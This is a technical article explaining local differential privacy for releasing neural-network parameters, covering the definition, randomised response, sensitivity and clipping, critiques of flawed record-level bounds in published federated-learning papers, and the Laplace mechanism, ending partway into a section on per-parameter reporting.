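# Laplace, Gaussian and multi-bit mechanisms for releasing neural-network parameters under local differential privacy

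## What local differential privacy promises when parameters are released

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a mathematical guarantee about data that its holder randomises before sending. The holder follows a published random procedure, designed so that the recipient would be almost equally likely to receive the same message if the private data were different. The idea began in survey research, as a way to get honest answers to embarrassing questions. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's collection of Chrome browser settings and Apple's statistics on emoji use among the modern applications of LDP.

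Neural networks raise the same problem on a larger scale. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts to fit the data. A hospital that has trained a network on private patient scans, for example, may want to send out the parameters without having to trust the recipient. Under LDP, the sender must randomise the parameters first, usually by adding Laplace or Gaussian noise or by sending a few randomised bits.

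### Why parameters give training data away

A network's weights contain no patient records, but training builds them from the contributions of individual examples, and for some networks an attacker can separate those contributions again. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, after long training, certain two-class networks approach a state in which the parameter vector equals a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's output at the training examples. Each gradient records how the output would change if each parameter moved slightly. An attacker who has the parameters can compute such gradients for any invented example, so the attack is a search for invented examples whose gradients, weighted and summed, reproduce the parameters.

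Each parameter gives one equation, and each candidate example adds one unknown per input value, plus one for its weight in the sum. A network with a million parameters and 784-pixel inputs therefore gives enough equations for roughly 1,270 candidates. Beyond that number, recovery generally fails, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on few examples leak the most. Recovery can also fail when there are enough equations. Shen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with a linear activation reveals only one weighted sum of its inputs. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a wide enough network with a cubic or higher-degree activation exactly determines the training examples closest to its decision boundary.

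A related attack, in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), uses the change in the parameters during training and the trained model's gradients. In federated learning, many clients (the parties with private data) train copies of a shared model and an aggregator averages the results. The aggregator sent out the starting parameters, so it can find the change by subtraction. The exact recovery theorems concern small, idealised networks and do not imply that a training set can be recovered from every released model. But a sender cannot easily tell whether its own data can be recovered, and attacks that only detect whether a given person's record was in the training data have much weaker requirements.

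How the recipient will use the parameters also matters. In federated learning, the aggregator needs only the average over n clients. *LDP-FL* (Sun, Qian and Chen, 2020) is designed for this setting. Each client trains locally and randomises its weights, then the cloud averages the weights it receives and returns the new model for another round. In other cases, a single sender gives a noisy model to a single recipient, who runs it as received, as when the hospital passes a diagnostic model to a clinic.

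### The definition

In central differential privacy, the original form, people hand their raw data to a trusted party, which computes a statistic or trains a model and adds noise before publishing. The guarantee covers only the published result, so it offers no protection if someone hacks the server, as NIST's 2020 post *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* points out. In local differential privacy, each sender adds noise before sending their data, so the platform "never sees raw values, even temporarily", as *Prophet Inequalities under Local Differential Privacy* (Azize, Molina and colleagues, 2026) puts it.

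Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, formalised the local model. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-LDP if, for every two possible inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

For a parameter release, x is the vector of d parameters that the sender holds, and ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, any output is at most about 10.5% more likely under one input than under another. At ε = 1, an output can be up to 2.72 times as likely, and a recipient who initially thought two candidate models equally likely can become at most 73% sure of one. Karmitsa and colleagues report that ε = 10 is common in deep learning, but it gives little protection, since the factor rises to about 22,000 and the recipient's certainty can reach 99.995%.

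Central differential privacy applies the same inequality only to datasets that differ in one record. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues treat each sender as a database with a single record, so any two such databases differ in one record. LDP must therefore cover every pair of parameter vectors that the sender might have held, however far apart. The noise must hide the largest possible distance between two such vectors, called the sensitivity, which is finite only if the sender first clips the parameters to a bounded range.

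A looser version, (ε, δ)-LDP, adds a small slack to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Locally Differentially Private Bayesian Inference* (2021) states the guarantee in this form, again for any two inputs. With δ = 0 the guarantee is called "pure". Even a small δ can allow full disclosure, because a procedure that sends the raw parameters with probability δ, and otherwise sends a fixed message, satisfies the inequality with ε = 0. Karmitsa and colleagues give the usual advice to set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people, so that the expected number whose raw parameters are exposed, δn, stays well under one. A lone sender has no n to compare with and should read δ as a possible probability that the model is released without protection.

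In theory, allowing a positive δ gives little advantage here. Raskhodnikova, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Local Node Differential Privacy*, cite a proof that for ordinary tabular data, where each sender reports once without feedback, a pure procedure can simulate any (ε, δ) procedure. Gaussian noise still requires a positive δ.

### Randomised response on one bit

The simplest procedure that meets the definition is one Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive survey questions. The respondent holds one bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and reports it truthfully with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, the probability of a true report is e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731 and that of a false report is 0.269. The ratio of the two is e, the largest the definition allows at this ε.

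Other values of p give other privacy budgets. In the version Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe, respondents tell the truth two times in three, so ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Karmitsa and colleagues use two coin tosses to produce the truth three times in four, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) showed in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* that Warner's method is an optimal way to survey a population while protecting the respondents.

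Suppose that 600 of 1,000 clients hold a 1 and all of them use ε = 1. The aggregator should expect about 546 ones, because 600 × 0.731 + 400 × 0.269 ≈ 546. Flipping therefore moves the expected share of ones from 0.6 to about 0.546, closer to one half. Since the aggregator knows p, it can correct for this by subtracting 0.269 from the observed share and dividing by 2p − 1, about 0.462. An observed share of 0.546 gives an estimate of about 0.600.

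The corrected figure is an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the true value. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from that value, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical error. For a single client, the correction turns a reported 1 into 1.58 and a reported 0 into −0.58, although the true bit can only be 0 or 1. The variance is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.96, nearly as large as the difference between 0 and 1.

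Because the clients flip independently, their errors largely cancel when averaged, and the variance of the mean is 0.92/n. With 1,000 clients the standard deviation falls to 0.030, or about 30 people in the count. A trusted party adding Laplace noise to the same count at the same ε would typically be off by one or two people. According to Raskhodnikova and colleagues' general rule for tabular data, the local error must be at least of order √n/ε where the central error must be of order 1/ε.

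### Three ways to randomise a vector

The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each parameter, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero and exponential decay on either side. The sender sets the noise scale to the ℓ1 sensitivity (the largest sum of absolute differences between two permitted vectors) divided by ε, which gives pure ε-local differential privacy.

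The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise scaled to the ℓ2 sensitivity, the largest straight-line distance between two permitted vectors. It provides (ε, δ)-LDP only for δ > 0.

The sampled multi-bit mechanism picks m of the d parameters at random, reports each as one randomised bit, and sends zero for the rest. The server then applies a correction that makes the result unbiased. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez (2020) devised the mechanism for users' data features in *Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*.

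The Laplace, Gaussian and multi-bit mechanisms are still easiest to find together in graph learning. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (2026) describes all three as ways of perturbing data values, along with the one-bit mechanism that the multi-bit one extends. None of the three was designed specifically for model parameters, but the definition of local differential privacy does not depend on what the numbers in a vector represent.

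### Budgets add up, and later computation is free

If a sender makes k releases about the same data with budgets ε₁ to ε_k, the whole series satisfies LDP with the sum of those budgets, and the δ values add as well. A sharper composition theorem, which Karmitsa and colleagues also state, lets the total ε grow more slowly if δ increases slightly. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 10, while the sharper theorem gives about 5.9 with an extra δ of 0.00001.

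Composition applies to parameter releases in several ways. The d parameters of one vector all come from the same data, so randomising each separately at ε gives a total privacy loss of dε. Sending the first layers of a network today and the last layer tomorrow also counts as two releases about the same data, and each round of federated training is a further release. Sending the same model twice with fresh noise doubles the privacy loss, because the recipient can average the two copies and cancel part of the noise. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez handle repeated requests by having each user store the first randomised vector and return it every time.

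Privacy budgets do not add up across separate people. If a thousand clients hold separate data and each releases once at ε = 1, each client has a guarantee of ε = 1.

Any computation on the output that does not use the private data again is called post-processing, and it leaves the guarantee intact. The aggregator's correction in the survey example is post-processing, and so is averaging. The recipient of a noisy model may round its weights, clip them again, or continue training on public data without weakening the guarantee. If the sender continues training the noisy model on the same private data and releases the result, that is a new release and uses additional privacy budget. Sun and colleagues rely on post-processing when the cloud sets the next round's weight ranges from the randomised weights it has already received.

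Composition also affects how to read their headline result, a 0.97% loss of accuracy at ε = 1 on the MNIST handwritten digits. That budget applies to each weight separately. The clients send weights one by one, anonymously and at random times, so that the cloud cannot tell which ones came from the same client. If the cloud could link them, the budgets would add up over the whole model.

### Averaged releases and single releases

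The single-bit calculation also applies to real-valued weights. Sun and colleagues clip each weight to an interval with range radius r (half its width). The client then reports one of two values outside the interval, with a higher probability of reporting the one nearer to the true weight. At ε = 1, these values lie 2.16r on either side of the centre. The report is unbiased, and its variance is at most 4.68r². The variance reaches this maximum at the centre of the range and is smaller by r² at the edge, although Sun and colleagues give the maximum as if it held for every weight. Averaging over n clients divides the variance by n, and therefore the typical error by √n.

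| Clients averaged, each at ε = 1 | Typical error in the share of ones | Typical error in one weight, r = 0.1, at the centre of its range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.0096 | 0.0022 |

The first row applies to a single recipient, for whom the noise stays at full size. Using one such report as it arrives gives a typical error of about 2r, while ignoring it and guessing the centre of the range gives an error of at most r. The recipient can't average the noise away across the model's different parameters, because they need the value of each one.

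The table also assumes a budget of 1 for every weight. If a sender instead splits a total budget of ε = 1 evenly across a block of 100,000 parameters, each parameter gets 0.00001, and the typical error in each rises to about 200,000r. An aggregator would need about 40 billion clients, more than the world's population, to bring that error down to r. Splitting the budget evenly is the crudest way to randomise a vector, and much of the reason for preferring one mechanism to another is to avoid such large errors. Still, the calculation shows why NIST wrote in 2020 that practitioners typically did not use the local model for machine learning.

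When a recipient averages many reports, each sender can use a small ε. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of reports needed to estimate a mean from Laplace-noised values grows as 1/ε², so halving ε requires four times as many clients. Unbiasedness matters a great deal in that setting, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. A recipient with only one report may prefer to pull every noisy weight towards the centre of its range, accepting some bias for a large cut in variance. This is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

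A recipient with parameters from only one client cannot average out the noise across the other n − 1 clients. Anonymous, shuffled uploads don't help either, because every weight is known to come from the same sender. The sender must instead reduce the noise before release by releasing fewer parameters, clipping them to a narrower range, choosing a mechanism that uses the privacy budget more efficiently, or accepting a larger ε.

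## Deciding what is protected and bounding the parameters

Sensitivity depends on which pairs of parameter vectors the recipient must not be able to tell apart, so the sender has to choose those pairs first. Papers on federated learning define the pairs in two ways and often call both "local", but the resulting noise levels can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Two meanings of "local"

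Client-level protection hides everything about a client's dataset, so the two inputs in the definition of LDP can be any two parameter vectors that the client might have sent, including vectors trained on datasets with no record in common. Record-level protection hides one record, so the two inputs are vectors trained on datasets that differ only in that record. The hope is that one record among thousands moves the vector very little.

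For the hospital with the diagnostic model, a client-level guarantee limits what the clinic can learn about any feature of the patient population, such as how many patients had a rare tumour. A record-level guarantee limits what the clinic can learn about one scan. It protects a patient with several scans less, because a pure guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records. At ε = 0.5 per scan, a patient with 20 scans has a guarantee of only ε = 10. At ε = 1 per record, the guarantee for a whole dataset of 1,200 records is ε = 1,200, which is effectively no protection.

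Schemes that add noise on the client's side can give the client different guarantees. Li, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *LaDP-FL*, describe their noise injection as local, but their neighbouring datasets differ in one sample and they assume a fully trusted server. The attacker is another client who studies the averaged model. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Convergence on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, assume a curious server and call their scheme LDP, but they divide the sensitivity by the number of records. Varun, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Stronger Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning*, distinguish client-level LDP from weaker guarantees. They credit Sun and colleagues with client-level LDP and object that some earlier schemes fall short of it.

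Client-level protection does not hide what all the clients have in common. Varun and colleagues simulated an attack on the two-valued reports of Sun and colleagues, for a weight that takes nearly the same value at every client. The server counts how often each of the two values arrives and solves for the weight. At ε = 1, after 50 rounds, its estimate was off by 0.46% of the width of the permitted range. Federated averaging itself requires the server to recover a mean from many noisy reports, though Varun and colleagues present this as a vulnerability. If the secret is a property shared by the clients' data, LDP is unsuitable, and the clients should not release the parameter that reveals it.

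### What clipping alone guarantees

A sender can clip parameters one at a time or all together. To clip them one at a time, it picks a public centre c, often zero, and moves any value outside the interval from c − r to c + r to the nearer end. Two clipped vectors then differ by at most 2r in any one parameter. Over d parameters, this gives

ℓ1 sensitivity = 2r + 2r + … + 2r = 2rd,

ℓ2 sensitivity = √(d · (2r)²) = 2r√d.

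A mechanism that randomises each parameter separately needs only the width of the interval, 2r.

To clip the whole vector, the sender computes its ℓ2 norm and, if this exceeds C, multiplies every parameter by C divided by the norm. Two clipped vectors are furthest apart when both have norm C and they point in opposite directions, so the ℓ2 sensitivity is 2C regardless of the number of parameters, d. The ℓ1 distance between two vectors is at most √d times their ℓ2 distance, so the ℓ1 sensitivity is at most 2C√d. Two vectors reach this limit if every parameter is C/√d in one and −C/√d in the other. A single parameter can still lie anywhere between −C and C.

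For example, a head that turns 64 features into scores for 10 classes has 640 weights and 10 biases, so d = 650. The table also gives the values for a block of 100,000 parameters.

| | Each parameter clipped to r = 0.1 | Whole vector clipped to C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 sensitivity, d = 650 | 130 | 51.0 |
| ℓ2 sensitivity, d = 650 | 5.10 | 2 |
| ℓ1 sensitivity, d = 100,000 | 20,000 | 632 |
| ℓ2 sensitivity, d = 100,000 | 63.2 | 2 |
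| Width of one parameter, any d | 0.2 | 2 |

Clipping to C = 1 looks much better in the table partly because it is a harsher restriction. It limits a typical parameter to 0.039 in the head and 0.0032 in the larger block. A fair comparison sets C = r√d, which is 2.55 for the head. Length clipping and per-parameter clipping then both have an ℓ1 sensitivity of 130 and an ℓ2 sensitivity of 5.10, but length clipping leaves unchanged every vector that per-parameter clipping leaves unchanged, and many others. So when the noise depends on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 sensitivity of the whole vector, length clipping distorts the parameters less for the same noise. Its drawback is that each parameter can now lie anywhere in an interval of width 5.10 instead of 0.2. Bit-based mechanisms require a narrow known interval for each parameter, so they need per-parameter clipping.

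These values hold for any architecture, data and training method because they depend only on the last operation before the noise is added, so they suit client-level protection. Record-level protection can give a much smaller sensitivity, but the sender has to prove something about training to claim it.

### Dividing by the number of records

The best-known small sensitivity value comes from *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2019). In its scheme, noising before model aggregation, each client trains, clips its whole weight vector to length C, adds Gaussian noise and uploads the result. The client-level ℓ2 sensitivity of this release is 2C, but Wei and colleagues use 2C/|D|, where |D| is the number of records the client holds. They tested the scheme on MNIST, whose 60,000 training images would give each of 50 clients 1,200 in an even split. With C = 1, dividing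 by |D| then reduces the sensitivity from 2 to 0.0017, and the noise in proportion.

The derivation first assumes that every local training step uses the client's entire dataset. It then treats the trained weight vector as an average over the records of the vectors that would minimise the loss on each record alone. Changing one record changes one of the |D| terms in this average. Each term has length at most C, so the average moves by at most 2C/|D|. This bound is correct for the average, but for most losses the trained weight vector does not equal that average.

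The formula does hold for estimating a mean by squared error. The loss on a record x is (w − x)², the best w for that record alone is x, and the best w for all the records is their average. With absolute error, |w − x|, the best w is the median instead. Suppose a client holds 1,201 records, 601 of them at −1 and 600 at +1. Training gives w = −1, but if one record changes from −1 to +1, training gives w = +1. The parameter moves by 2, the full client-level value of 2C, while the formula gives a bound of 0.0017. Both losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), so the formula can fail even without the non-convex losses of neural networks.

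For a neural network classifier, the average itself makes little sense. Such a network can usually lower its loss on a single image by becoming more confident, so no finite weight vector minimises that loss. Two networks can also compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, but averaging their weights generally produces a different function. Wei and colleagues assume convexity only in their convergence analysis, and their experiments use a network with 256 hidden units, whose loss is not convex. The experiments used ε between 50 and 100. At ε = 50, the definition allows an output to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under one input as under another, so the experiments would be weak evidence of privacy even with a correct sensitivity.

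Rajkumar, Goswami and colleagues published this criticism in *Comment on 'Federated Learning with Differential Privacy'*. They show that some of the derivations are invalid, so the bounds fail for some loss functions, and that both the sensitivity and the noise need correcting. The median example shows that a bound for all loss functions must be at least 2C, and clipping already guarantees a bound of 2C. A separate comment with a nearly identical title, *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"* (Talaei and Izadi, 2024), corrects only the convergence theorem, where Wei and colleagues applied an inequality in the wrong direction. Talaei and Izadi keep the division by the number of records in their own result.

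### Following one record through training

A sounder attempt at a record-level bound follows the training steps. Suppose two clients start from the same public weights, hold datasets that differ in one record, and limit each record's gradient to length G. With batches of γ records and a learning rate η, their first gradients differ by at most 2G/γ, so their weights differ by at most 2ηG/γ after one step. *Concentrated Differentially Private and Utility Preserving Federated Learning* (2020) adds this up over τ local steps to reach 2ητG/γ. But the proof compares the two gradients at the same weights. After the first step the weights differ, so the gradients of all the shared records differ too.

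The effect of early differences between models depends on the loss. In some convex problems each gradient step is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two weight vectors closer together, so early differences fade. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) uses this property to show that the effect of noise injected s steps earlier shrinks at least geometrically in s. For non-convex training, *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) splits the sensitivity of a round into a part from the differing data and a part from the models having already drifted apart. The second part is the existing gap multiplied by a factor that is always above 1, so the bound tends to diverge over many rounds. The real gap may stay small, but a privacy guarantee can rely only on what the sender can prove.

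The growth can be fast. If each step can widen the existing gap by 10%, the bound after 100 steps is about 138,000 times the first-step gap, against 100 times if the gaps merely added up. A cruder limit is lower by then. Each client's parameters have moved at most ητG from the common starting point, so the two sets are at most 2ητG apart, which is 120,000 times the first-step gap for batches of 1,200 records. This limit doesn't depend on the number of records, so dividing by that number has gained nothing.

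Li and colleagues use this cruder limit in *LaDP-FL*. Their sensitivity is 2ηEG, where E is the number of local training epochs and each epoch is a single step on the client's whole dataset. This sensitivity does not shrink as the dataset grows, and it holds for any two datasets, although they define privacy for datasets that differ in a single record. They then add noise only to layers with large weights, which leaves the other layers unprotected whatever sensitivity is used.

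The client has to add noise during training to get a record-level guarantee that is really smaller. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) adds Gaussian noise to every gradient before it leaves the client. With K records in a batch and a loss whose gradient never exceeds length L, each gradient has sensitivity 2L/K. This sensitivity can be calculated by comparing gradients at the same weights because the recipient has already seen the earlier noisy gradients, which determine the current weights. Composition then adds up the budgets of the steps. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) counts the budget as if the client released every local step, although the client releases only their sum. It cites a finding that hiding the intermediate steps brings no benefit in general.

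This accounting is pessimistic for many records. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) analyses each record separately and shows that, on common benchmarks, noisy gradient training leaks much less about many records than the general guarantee allows. Records with similar neighbours in the dataset benefit most, while outliers, which are likely to include patients with rare diseases, benefit least.

Software can also exceed a sensitivity bound that is correct in theory. *Sensitivity Inflation from Cross-Record Precision Routing in Private Quantized Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the effect of adding one record to a seven-record batch when fine-tuning the language model OPT-125M with low-precision weights. In the worst case, the change in the summed gradients exceeded the clipping bound by 6.5%. When the records were processed in isolation, the change stayed within the bound. A client-level release is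 easier to verify, because the sender clips one finished vector just before adding noise and can measure its length directly.

### Noise added after training

Training with noise in every step is slow to tune, since a new ε means a new training run. Zagardo (2024), in *Too Good to be True*, proposes DP-Weights, which would let a sender train once with clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to the finished weights. The noise has standard deviation

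σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · EηC/(εNB) + 0.00976/ε^0.078,

where E is the number of epochs (passes through the data), C the length to which training clips the gradients, N the number of records and B the batch size. The fraction EηC/(NB), without the ε, is supposed to be the sensitivity.

Zagardo reasons that the weights can move only in proportion to the learning rate η, the clipping length C and the number of epochs E, then divides by the number of records N and the batch size B without deriving the division. This gives a sensitivity of EηC/(NB). But each record appears in one batch per epoch, where it moves the weights by up to ηC/B, so over E epochs it contributes up to EηC/B directly. That is N times the claimed value, before allowing for any effect on later gradients. In Zagardo's experiments, with 10 epochs, 1,000 records, a learning rate of 0.00005, C = 1 and batches of 10, the formula gives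 a sensitivity of 0.00000005, while the direct contribution alone is up to 0.00005. The weights trained on any two datasets can differ by at most 0.1, because each run takes 1,000 steps of length at most 0.00005.

With these settings, the sensitivity has almost no influence on the noise. At ε = 1, the first term of σ is about 0.0000003 and the second is 0.00976. Zagardo chose the constants in the second term so that the noisy model would match the perplexity (a measure of how well a language model predicts text) of a model trained with noisy gradients. Raising ε from 1 to 1,000 lowers this term only to 0.0057, so the stated privacy budget has little effect on the noise. The noise might still be enough to protect typical records. But if two candidate models differ by the full limit of 0.1, the difference is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise, too large to hide from a recipient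 who has both models in mind.

Zagardo also checked the privacy condition by simulation and with an automated theorem prover. Both checks shift a weight by EηC/(NB) and test whether the noise hides the shift, so neither can reveal an error in that value. The only other evidence is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell the 1,000 training records of a GPT-2 model from 1,000 others. Measured by ROC AUC, or how well it ranks training records above the others, the attack did better against DP-Weights than against training with noisy gradients. In the experiments that varied the number of epochs, its ROC AUC against DP-Weights was not significantly lower than against a model without noise, although its accuracy, precision and recall were significantly lower. Zagardo concedes that the formula does not account correctly for batch size and warns that the method may protect less than others.

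Resisting such an attack would not have established the guarantee. *DPMLBench* (2023) found that clipping each record's gradient without adding noise gives strong resistance to membership inference, probably because the model overfits less. A model trained that way has no differential privacy guarantee, and DP-Weights requires the same clipping. Someone who already has a trained model and wants a provable guarantee should therefore clip the weights, or their change from a public starting point, and use the client-level sensitivity.

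### Choosing the bounds without using the private weights

The bounds r and C must not depend on the client's data, because the recipient can often infer them from the output. Suppose a client sets r to its own largest absolute weight, 0.37, and uses the two-valued report of Sun and colleagues at ε = 1. Every report is then 0.80 or −0.80, and the recipient can divide the absolute value by 2.16 to recover the largest weight exactly. A client with a different largest weight could not have sent those values, so the probability ratio in the definition of LDP is infinite. Laplace and Gaussian noise reveal the bound less directly. If Gaussian noise dominates the 650 parameters of the head, the recipient can estimate the noise level from their spread to within about 3%, then calculate the bound from it.

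Some schemes deliberately set the clipping bound or sensitivity from private data. Weng and colleagues set each layer's clipping length from the median length of the clients' own unclipped updates. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023) correctly notes that gradients shrink as training converges, so a fixed bound adds more noise than late rounds need. It proposes calculating sensitivity from the length of the actual gradients. But sensitivity must cover every vector the client might have held, and the length of one private gradient does not bound the lengths of the others.

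The sender can find a bound more safely by training the same architecture on public data and seeing how large the parameters become, or by publishing a schedule that lowers C from round to round. In federated learning, the aggregator can use earlier noisy releases, as Sun and colleagues do, without further privacy loss. Clients can also help estimate a bound privately by each reporting one randomised bit that indicates whether their vector is longer than a proposed C. With 1,000 clients at ε = 1, the aggregator learns the share of longer vectors to within about 0.03. This ε adds to the privacy budget for the parameters. A lone sender's single bit would be false 27% of the time at the same ε, so public data is a better basis for its bound.

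The noise grows in proportion to r or C, so a bound that is too loose reduces accuracy unnecessarily, but one that is too tight distorts the model. Suppose the head's 650 parameters are roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Clipping at r = 0.1 changes about 30 of them. Doubling r to 0.2 would leave nearly all of those unchanged but double the noise in all 650, while halving r to 0.05 would halve the noise but change about 206.

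The best clipping range depends on the number of clients. Noise averages out across clients, but clipping error does not, because clients with similar large weights all lose the same part of them. The range can therefore be wider when the recipient averages thousands of releases than when it has only one. It can also differ between layers.

Clipping a head by length also preserves its predictions. The same 650 parameters have a total length of about 1.27, so clipping to C = 1 multiplies all of them by 0.78. Every class score shrinks by the same factor, so the model picks the same class for every input, but with less confidence. Per-parameter clipping can change the predictions because it changes some weights and not others.

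### Releasing the update instead of the weights

If training starts from weights that the recipient already has, the sender can release the update, which is the trained weights minus the starting weights. The recipient then adds the starting weights back, which is post-processing and so does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Clipping the update to the range from −r to r is the same as clipping each trained weight to within r of its public starting value.

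Fine-tuning usually changes each weight by much less than the weight's own size, so updates can have smaller bounds than weights. If the head's weights need r = 0.1 but its updates fit within r = 0.01, the ℓ1 sensitivity falls from 130 to 13 and the ℓ2 sensitivity from 5.10 to 0.51, which reduces the noise in the final weights to a tenth. Clipping updates also does less harm, because even a heavily clipped update leaves the recipient near a working public model, while heavily clipped weights can produce a model that does not work.

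*Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2023) takes this approach, with each client clipping and noising the difference between its weights before and after local training. It also shows that training that seeks flat regions of the loss gives a tighter bound on the average distance between two such updates. Sensitivity is the largest possible distance, however, so the worst-case guarantee has to come from the clipping. Wei and colleagues could have gained from releasing updates instead of weights, because their clients' training penalises distance from the previous global model. The trained weights stay near values that the server already knows, but the clipping bound has to cover the weights' full norm.

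The starting weights must be public, or must come from an earlier private release whose privacy budget the sender has already counted. The global model in federated learning qualifies because it is an average of noisy uploads, and so does an openly published backbone. A head that starts from random values may change so much in training that its update has as large a norm as its final weights, in which case the sender gains little by sending the update instead of the weights.

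With plain gradient descent, the client can fix C before training. If every step uses a gradient of length at most G, then τ steps at learning rate η produce an update no longer than ητG, so clipping to C = ητG does not change it. For Zagardo's GPT-2 run, this gives C = 0.05 for the whole model. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients after clipping, so a client that uses one has to clip the finished update.

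## The Laplace mechanism

Once the sender has clipped the parameters or their update and knows the sensitivity, it can add Laplace noise, the oldest way to randomise them. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the mechanism and showed that a trusted server could protect its answers by adding noise in proportion to their sensitivity. *Training Generative Models from Privatized Data via Entropic Optimal Transport* (Reshetova, Chen and Özgür, 2023) restates the mechanism for local privacy.

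The noise has the density

f(y) = (1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b),

where b = Δ₁/ε is the scale and Δ₁ the ℓ1 sensitivity. The sender draws the noise independently for each parameter. It has mean zero, so the release is unbiased, and its variance is 2b².

### Why the guarantee is pure

Suppose the recipient sees the vector z. If the sender held x, the density of z is the product over all parameters of (1/2b) · e^(−|zᵢ − xᵢ|/b). For another vector x′ it is the same product with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ. The constants cancel in the ratio of the two, which leaves

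exp( Σᵢ (|zᵢ − x′ᵢ| − |zᵢ − xᵢ|) / b ).

By the triangle inequality, each term in the sum is at most |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, so the sum is at most the ℓ1 distance between x and x′, which is at most Δ₁. The ratio is therefore at most e^(Δ₁/b) = e^ε. This bound holds at every z, so it holds for every set of outputs with δ = 0. The proof assumes continuous noise, which floating-point arithmetic only approximates.

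The bound is tight. If every parameter is r in one vector and −r in the other, and every coordinate of z exceeds r, the ratio is exactly e^ε, so any smaller scale would break the guarantee.

### What each extra parameter costs

With each parameter clipped to radius r, the ℓ1 sensitivity is 2rd, so

b = 2rd/ε, and the variance per parameter is 2b² = 8r²d²/ε².

Releasing the parameters one by one, each with a budget of ε/d, requires a noise scale of 2r/(ε/d) = 2rd/ε, the same as releasing them as one vector. The table gives the results for ε = 1 and r = 0.1.

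| Parameters released | Scale b | Variance per parameter | Typical error per parameter | Clients needed to average the error down to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 800 |
| 650 | 130 | 33,800 | 184 | 3,380,000 |

A single release of the 650-parameter head is useless. About 99.9% of the noisy weights fall outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1. If the recipient clips them back to that range, each becomes 0.1 or −0.1, and a weight with a true value of 0.1 gets the right sign 50.04% of the time. Clipping the whole head to length C = 1 lowers the noise scale only to 51.

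For a single recipient, a Laplace release is better than guessing the centre of the range only if its typical error is below r, which requires ε above 2.83d. This threshold is 2.83 for one parameter, 28 for ten and about 1,840 for the head.

### The shape of the noise

The Laplace density has a sharp peak and tails that fall off more slowly than those of a normal distribution. A draw exceeds t times b in absolute value with probability e^(−t), so half of all draws are smaller than 0.69b in magnitude and one in 100 is larger than 4.6b. With a normal distribution of the same variance, half the draws would be smaller than 0.95b and only about one in 900 would be larger than 4.6b. Laplace noise therefore changes most parameters relatively little and a few by a large amount.

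Take a head released with b = 0.1, which costs ε = 1,300 for weights clipped to r = 0.1, or ε = 130 for updates clipped to r = 0.01. The median change is 0.07, but the largest of the 650 changes averages about 0.7. Its effect depends on where it falls:

- In a weight, it changes the score of one class by 0.7 times the value of one feature. An input for which that feature is zero is unaffected.
- In a bias, it shifts the score of one class by 0.7 for every input, so the model favours or neglects that class in every close case.
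- In a normalisation scale, a learned number that multiplies one whole channel of features, it affects every input and every later layer. A drop of 0.7 in a scale of 1 leaves the channel at 30% of its strength, and a drop of more than 1 reverses its sign.

The recipient can limit such damage by clipping the noisy values to the public range, which is post-processing. Outliers matter much less when an aggregator averages values from many clients, because the average of many independent Laplace draws is approximately normal.

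The sharp peak of Laplace noise probably doesn't help a neural network much. Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, studied noise densities proportional to e^(−|y|^β/σ), where β = 1 is Laplace noise and β = 2 is Gaussian. When they trained networks with noisy gradients and tuned the other settings for each β between 1 and 2, Gaussian noise did at least as well as the rest. But their training adds noise over many steps and allows a positive δ, so the result may not carry over to a single release with δ = 0.

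### Reporting one parameter at a time

When an aggregator needs only an average, a client can avoid splitting its privacy budget across the d parameters. The client picks one parameter uniformly at random, adds Laplace noise of scale 2r/ε, multiplies the result by d and reports zero for the others. The choice of parameter does not depend on the private data, so it reveals nothing about them, and the single noisy value satisfies ε-LDP.

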